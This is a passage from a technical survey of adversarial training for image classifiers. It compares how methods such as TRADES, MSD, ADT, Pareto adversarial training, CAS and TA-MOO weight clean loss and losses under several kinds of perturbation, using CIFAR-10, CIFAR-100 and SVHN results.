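CA-AT claims that turning the update towards the clean gradient makes a network much more robust as well as more accurate. This still conflicts with ExGrad's experiments, in which a larger clean coefficient lowered robust accuracy. CA-AT's gains shrank or disappeared under targeted attacks, which weakens its evidence. No experiment compares the two methods directly.

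### What reweighting contributes

Each row of the next table shows the effect of a single change on CIFAR-10, in percentage points. The papers use different networks and training recipes, so the effect sizes are only roughly comparable.

| Change | Clean | Robust | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raising β in TRADES from 3 to 9 | −2.5 | +2.4 | AutoAttack |
| ExGrad's solver with two gradients, instead of adversarial training | +0.4 | 0.0 | PGD-20 |
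| AR-AT's automatic loss weights, instead of fixed ones | −0.6 | 0.0 | PGD-20 |
| RAMP's projection | +0.3 | +0.9 | AutoAttack |
| Adding AWP to adversarial training | −0.4 | +2.0 | AutoAttack |
| Separate normalization in AR-AT | +1.4 | +1.5 | AutoAttack |
| Adding the stop-gradient to separate normalization | +1.2 | +1.3 | AutoAttack |
| ARNAS's network layout | +2.8 | +4.1 | PGD-20 |

The methods in the first four rows change how training balances clean and adversarial learning. They either raise one accuracy and lower the other, or gain less than a point. AR-AT's automatic weighting puts more weight on the adversarial loss as clean accuracy improves. On the ResNet-18 in the table, fixed weights of 1 on the adversarial loss and 0.5 on the clean loss did slightly better. On WideResNet-34-10, automatic weighting gave 2.4 points higher accuracy under PGD-20 than the most robust of five fixed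 settings, but 0.9 points lower clean accuracy.

The larger improvements come from changing the loss, the normalization or the architecture. ExGrad's result on CIFAR-100 is the best evidence that reweighting can improve results further when combined with such changes, since AWP alone did worse on both measures. However, ExGrad's coefficients may not need to vary, because holding them at their average values on CIFAR-10 at R = 1 kept about three-quarters of the gain over AWP under PGD-20. ExGrad should therefore be compared with a sweep of fixed coefficients, including negative ones, using AutoAttack.

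## Training against several kinds of attack at once

A network that resists one kind of perturbation may fail against another. An L∞ attack, the kind used in most of the experiments above, limits the change to each pixel value. An L2 attack limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, and an L1 attack limits the sum of the absolute changes, so it can alter a few pixels a lot. Spatial attacks rotate, shift or bend the image. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (Maini, Wong and Kolter, 2020) reports that a CIFAR-10 network trained against L∞ attacks was 50.7% accurate under those attacks but only 16.0% under L1 attacks.

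Methods for resisting several kinds of attack, such as Jiang and Singh's RAMP, train on perturbations of each kind. Each kind of attack is then a task with its own adversarial loss, and the tasks share all the network's parameters.

### Average and worst-case objectives

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, defined the two standard ways to combine these losses. If J1, J2 and J3 are the losses on one image under three attacks, training can minimise the mean over all images of either

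(J1 + J2 + J3) / 3 or max(J1, J2, J3).

The average objective is the same as equal weights. The worst-case objective trains on only the most damaging perturbation of each image. The two can prefer different models. Suppose two models have these losses on every image:

| Model | L1 | L2 | L∞ | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.80 | 1.5 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.93 | 1.0 |

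The average objective selects A, which suits a user who expects all three attacks equally often. If the attacker will instead choose the most harmful of the three, B is the better choice, and the worst-case objective selects it.

The matching test measures are average robust accuracy and union accuracy. Union accuracy is the share of images that a network classifies correctly under every attack, and it can be far below the accuracy under any single attack. If a network misclassifies 30% of images under each of three attacks, its union accuracy is 70% when the misclassified images are the same and 10% when they don't overlap.

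The worst-case objective can use a different attack for each image. MGDA, IMTL and PCGrad normally give each task one weight for the whole batch, so they can't select an attack for each image separately.

### How much the attacks conflict

Tramèr and Boneh prove that robustness to one attack can rule out robustness to another. They use a constructed example from Tsipras and colleagues, in which a small L∞ attack reverses all 10,000 weak features but barely changes the strong one, so a classifier that relies on the weak features fails. An L1 attack with a budget of 2 changes the sum of the weak features, which is about 300, by at most 2, but it can flip the strong feature and defeat a classifier that relies on it. No classifier can have an average error below 50% over the two attacks, which is the error of a classifier that always gives the same answer.

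The conflict is milder on photographs. Tramèr and Boneh trained CIFAR-10 networks against L∞ attacks at 4/255 and L1 attacks at 2000/255. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Training | Average | Union |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ attacks only | 44.9 | 16.4 |
| L1 attacks only | 60.0 | 53.1 |
| Average objective | 62.5 | 59.4 |
| Worst-case objective | 64.1 | 61.1 |
| Ideal without a trade-off | 68.6 | 66.2 |

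The last row shows what one network would score if it matched each specialist under that specialist's attack and its failures under the two attacks overlapped as much as possible. Training on both attacks came within about seven points of this ideal score.

The worst-case objective did better on both measures, but by less than two points on a test of 1,000 images. When rotations and shifts replaced the L1 attack, the average objective gave 73.0% average accuracy and 65.2% union accuracy, and the worst-case objective gave 72.4% and 65.7%. These differences are too small to show that either objective is better.

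Networks trained with either objective reached 100% accuracy on the training images and fell short only on new ones. Conflict between the training losses was therefore probably not the main obstacle, so a weighting scheme can help less unless it also improves generalisation.

### Finding the worst perturbation

Training on the worst-case objective normally involves running a separate PGD attack for each kind of perturbation and keeping the most damaging result. Maini and colleagues argue that these attacks are too narrow because each uses only its own kind of step. Their method, multi steepest descent (MSD), builds a single perturbation. At each iteration, it tries L∞, L2 and L1 steps from the current perturbation, projects each result to fit that attack's budget, and continues from the one with the highest loss.

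On handwritten digits, MSD reached 58.4% union accuracy, compared with 42.1% for the ordinary worst-case method and 34.9% for the average objective. On CIFAR-10, MSD again did best, with 47.0%, but the average objective (40.6%) beat the ordinary worst-case method (34.9%).

Gradient masking is part of the reason that training against several attacks is difficult on digit images. Many networks resisted gradient attacks but failed under attacks that don't use gradients, as Tramèr and Boneh had also found. Maini and colleagues found that the ordinary worst-case method exceeded 40% union accuracy in only 10% of the training settings they tried, while MSD exceeded 50% in about 40% of its settings.

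### Weighting attacks by their losses

Xiao, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Smoothness-weighted Adversarial Training for Multiple Perturbations with Its Stability Analysis*, kept the average objective but gave each attack its own step size. In theory, an attack whose loss has a more slowly changing gradient can take longer steps. Their method, ADT, estimates this from the loss itself and multiplies each attack's gradient by

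average loss over the attacks / loss under this attack.

For model A above, the weights are 2.0 for L1, 1.6 for L2 and 0.53 for L∞. ADT therefore gives the most weight to the attack that the network resists best, the opposite of the worst-case objective. Dividing a loss's gradient by the loss gives the gradient of its logarithm, so ADT follows the gradient of the sum of the log losses, which IMTL-L also roughly minimises.

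Compared with equal weights, ADT raised average robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 56.91% to 59.16% and clean accuracy from 85.28% to 85.87%. On CIFAR-100, it raised robust accuracy from 33.73% to 35.39% but lowered clean accuracy by 0.3 points. These are averages over five runs, with standard deviations of at most 0.41 points for robust accuracy. However, the tests used PGD, not AutoAttack.

Accuracy under L∞ attacks on CIFAR-10 rose by 2.8 points, even though ADT tends to reduce the relative weight of the attack with the highest loss. Longer steps may explain the gain, since the weights for model A average 1.38, which acts partly like a higher learning rate. Xiao and colleagues intended this effect, but tuning the learning rate separately for equal weights would show whether the differences between the weights also matter.

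Sun, Li and Lin (2021), in *Pareto Adversarial Robustness*, balance four losses. One is the clean loss, and the others come from PGD, from an attack that moves neighbouring pixels, and from an attack that rotates, shifts and scales the whole image. At each step, their method, Pareto adversarial training, chooses non-negative weights αi that add up to 1 and minimise the expected value of

Σ (αiJi − αjJj)², summed over all pairs of losses.

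The user also sets r, the required sum of the three weighted adversarial losses. A higher r moves weight away from the clean loss. Without this requirement, and if the losses don't vary between batches, the weighted losses are all equal at the solution, so each weight is inversely proportional to its loss, as in ADT.

Despite its name, this method doesn't use gradients to choose the weights. It has no better guarantee of reaching a Pareto-optimal network than equal weights do.

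The method's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, averaged over the three attacks, was 66.1%, compared with 64.8% for the average objective and 59.1% for the worst-case objective. The differences grew when Sun and colleagues raised the PGD budget in training to 16/255. The table gives each robust accuracy in per cent, averaged over several attack strengths.

| Training | Clean | PGD | Local shifts | Rotation and scaling |
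|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average objective | 56.39 | 64.11 | 82.45 | 51.36 |
| Pareto training, r = 3.7 | 79.69 | 58.70 | 77.62 | 67.56 |
| Pareto training, r = 4.2 | 61.53 | 65.19 | 82.38 | 52.04 |

At r = 4.2, the method matched or beat the average objective on everything except local shifts, where it was 0.07 points behind. At r = 3.7, it had somewhat lower robustness but much higher clean accuracy. But Sun and colleagues' average objective leaves out the clean loss, so a sweep of fixed weights over all four losses would be a fairer baseline.

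In their experiments, PGD produces the highest loss on more and more images as the PGD budget grows, so training with the worst-case objective becomes almost the same as training against PGD alone. The objective therefore works best when the attacks have similar strength.

### Training on one attack at a time

Generating every kind of perturbation for each update takes a lot of computation when there are many attacks. In *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) considered 21, including L∞, L2 and L1 attacks and distortions such as fog, blur and JPEG compression. Their method, CAS, uses only one attack per update.

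CAS treats the choice of attack as a multi-armed bandit problem, like that of a gambler deciding which slot machines to play without knowing their payouts. It gives each attack a reward based on how quickly that attack's loss has been falling and how the other attacks' losses changed while it was in use. CAS picks attacks with high rewards more often, and adds a bonus for attacks it has rarely tried.

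The researchers fine-tuned robust networks for ten epochs and repeated each experiment five times. The table gives clean accuracy, then weighted average robust accuracy, both as percentages. SVHN is a dataset of photographed house numbers.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One random attack per update | 84.62 / 51.41 | 57.92 / 27.53 | 93.32 / 55.91 | 2,387 |
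| CAS | 85.26 / 51.79 | 58.54 / 27.99 | 93.86 / 57.76 | 2,408 |
| Average over all attacks | 84.56 / 51.46 | 57.78 / 27.43 | 93.02 / 56.33 | 47,241 |
| PCGrad over all attacks | 84.44 / 52.07 | 57.86 / 28.14 | 93.22 / 57.58 | 47,824 |

CAS achieved 0.3 to 1.4 points higher robust accuracy than averaging over all attacks, in about a twentieth of the time. Most of the time saved comes from using one attack per update, since choosing the attack at random was just as fast and almost as accurate as averaging. On CIFAR-10, CAS's lead over random choice is about as large as the variation between runs.

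PCGrad improved robust accuracy over the average by 0.6 to 1.3 points, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. It took 1% longer, because both methods spend most of their time generating perturbations. This is some of the best evidence for a gradient scheme in adversarial training, but the comparison did not include a sweep of fixed weights or union accuracy.

### MGDA inside the attack

MGDA can also build the perturbation itself. In *Generating Adversarial Examples with Task Oriented Multi-Objective Optimization*, Bui, Le and colleagues (2023) looked for a single perturbation that fools four networks. Each network's loss is a task, and the attack combines the gradients of these losses with respect to the pixels while the networks' weights stay fixed. The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 images for which the attack fooled all four networks with perturbations of up to 8/255.

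| Weighting | Four different architectures | Four ResNet-18s |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 28.21 | 28.17 |
| PCGrad | 28.25 | 28.30 |
| CAGrad | 30.23 | 35.22 |
| MGDA | 25.16 | 32.50 |
| TA-MOO | 38.01 | 41.01 |

When the attacked networks had different architectures, MGDA did worse than equal weights because it gave EfficientNet about half of the total weight. MGDA gives more weight to smaller gradients, and EfficientNet's gradient had an average length of 0.98, compared with 4.3 to 7.4 for the others. The resulting attack fooled EfficientNet on 56% of images but GoogLeNet on only 37%. With four similar networks, the gradients had similar lengths and MGDA beat equal weights. Conflict between gradients seems to have mattered little, since PCGrad, which changes only conflicting gradients, gave almost the same results as equal weights.

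TA-MOO, the task-oriented variant that Bui and colleagues introduced, checks at each step which networks the perturbation already fools. It then adds a penalty to MGDA's objective:

(sum of the squared weights of the fooled networks) + (1 − total weight of the others)² / (number of others).

If the perturbation fools two of four networks, equal weights give a penalty of 0.25. Putting all the weight on the other two reduces the penalty to zero, so the attack concentrates on the networks it has not yet fooled.

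The same problem arose when one perturbation had to work under seven image transformations, such as flips and changes in brightness. This time the vertical flip dominated. MGDA succeeded under all seven transformations for 21.25% of images, equal weights for 25.98% and TA-MOO for 31.10%. MinMax, an existing method that focuses on the task with the lowest loss, reached 30.54%, so a worst-case rule achieved most of TA-MOO's gain over equal weights without MGDA.

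Training on these perturbations gave a similar ranking. For an ensemble of three small networks, robust accuracy under PGD was 32.78% after ordinary adversarial training, 33.04% with MGDA, 37.28% with MinMax and 38.22% with TA-MOO.

### Distributionally robust training

Distributionally robust training protects against changes in the data as a whole. For each task, it minimises the loss under the worst reweighting of the training examples, so examples with high losses count more. A penalty discourages reweightings that move too far from the original data. *From Dual Tracking to Clipping* combines this training with MGDA in two new methods, Double-Clip and Double-Loop.

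The table shows accuracy (%) on images of two overlapping digits under the one-step attack FGSM at three perturbation budgets. MoCo and plain MGDA are existing solvers.

| Method | No attack | 0.01 | 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double-Clip | 95.66 | 83.48 | 57.13 |
| MoCo | 94.49 | 77.69 | 56.43 |
| Double-Loop | 92.80 | 72.81 | 51.63 |
| MGDA | 89.44 | 62.61 | 48.30 |

Both new methods were more robust than plain MGDA, but MoCo beat Double-Loop at every budget. The existing solvers also used the reweighted losses, so the experiment compares ways of minimising these losses and doesn't show whether the reweighting helps. The more robust networks were also more accurate without an attack, so better training in general may explain part of their lead. The experiment did not include equal weights. The digits are far simpler than photographs, and FGSM is a weak attack.

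### When the attacker can choose

If the attacker can choose the kind of attack for each image, union accuracy is the relevant measure. Maini et al. and Xiao et al. both measured it on CIFAR-10 with the same architecture and the same L1, L2 and L∞ budgets. The table gives average robust accuracy, then union accuracy, in per cent.

| Training | Maini and colleagues | Xiao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
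| Average objective | 53.8 / 40.6 | 56.9 / 43.3 |
| Worst-case objective, separate attacks | 48.7 / 34.9 | 54.8 / 46.1 |
| Worst-case objective, MSD | 55.1 / 47.0 | 57.5 / 47.0 |
| ADT | not tested | 59.2 / 46.1 |

The evidence favours the worst-case objective with MSD, which had the highest union accuracy in both studies and beat equal weights by 3.7 to 6.4 points. The version with separate attacks is less dependable, as it did much better in the later study than in the earlier one. The later study used 50 attack steps in training and averaged the network's weights over time, but its test attacks also differed.

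ADT came within a percentage point of MSD's union accuracy and had higher average and clean accuracy, so it is a reasonable choice for someone who cares about both union and average accuracy. The case for Pareto-seeking weights is weaker, because none of these studies used MGDA or IMTL to weight the training losses of different attacks, and PCGrad and Pareto adversarial training improved only average accuracy.

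An attacker may also combine attacks, for example by using part of the rotation budget and part of the L∞ budget on the same image. Against such mixtures, the accuracy of Tramèr and Boneh's worst-case network for rotations, shifts and L∞ attacks fell from 65.7% to 56.0%. The accuracy of their network for L1 and L∞ attacks fell only from 61.1% to 58.0%.
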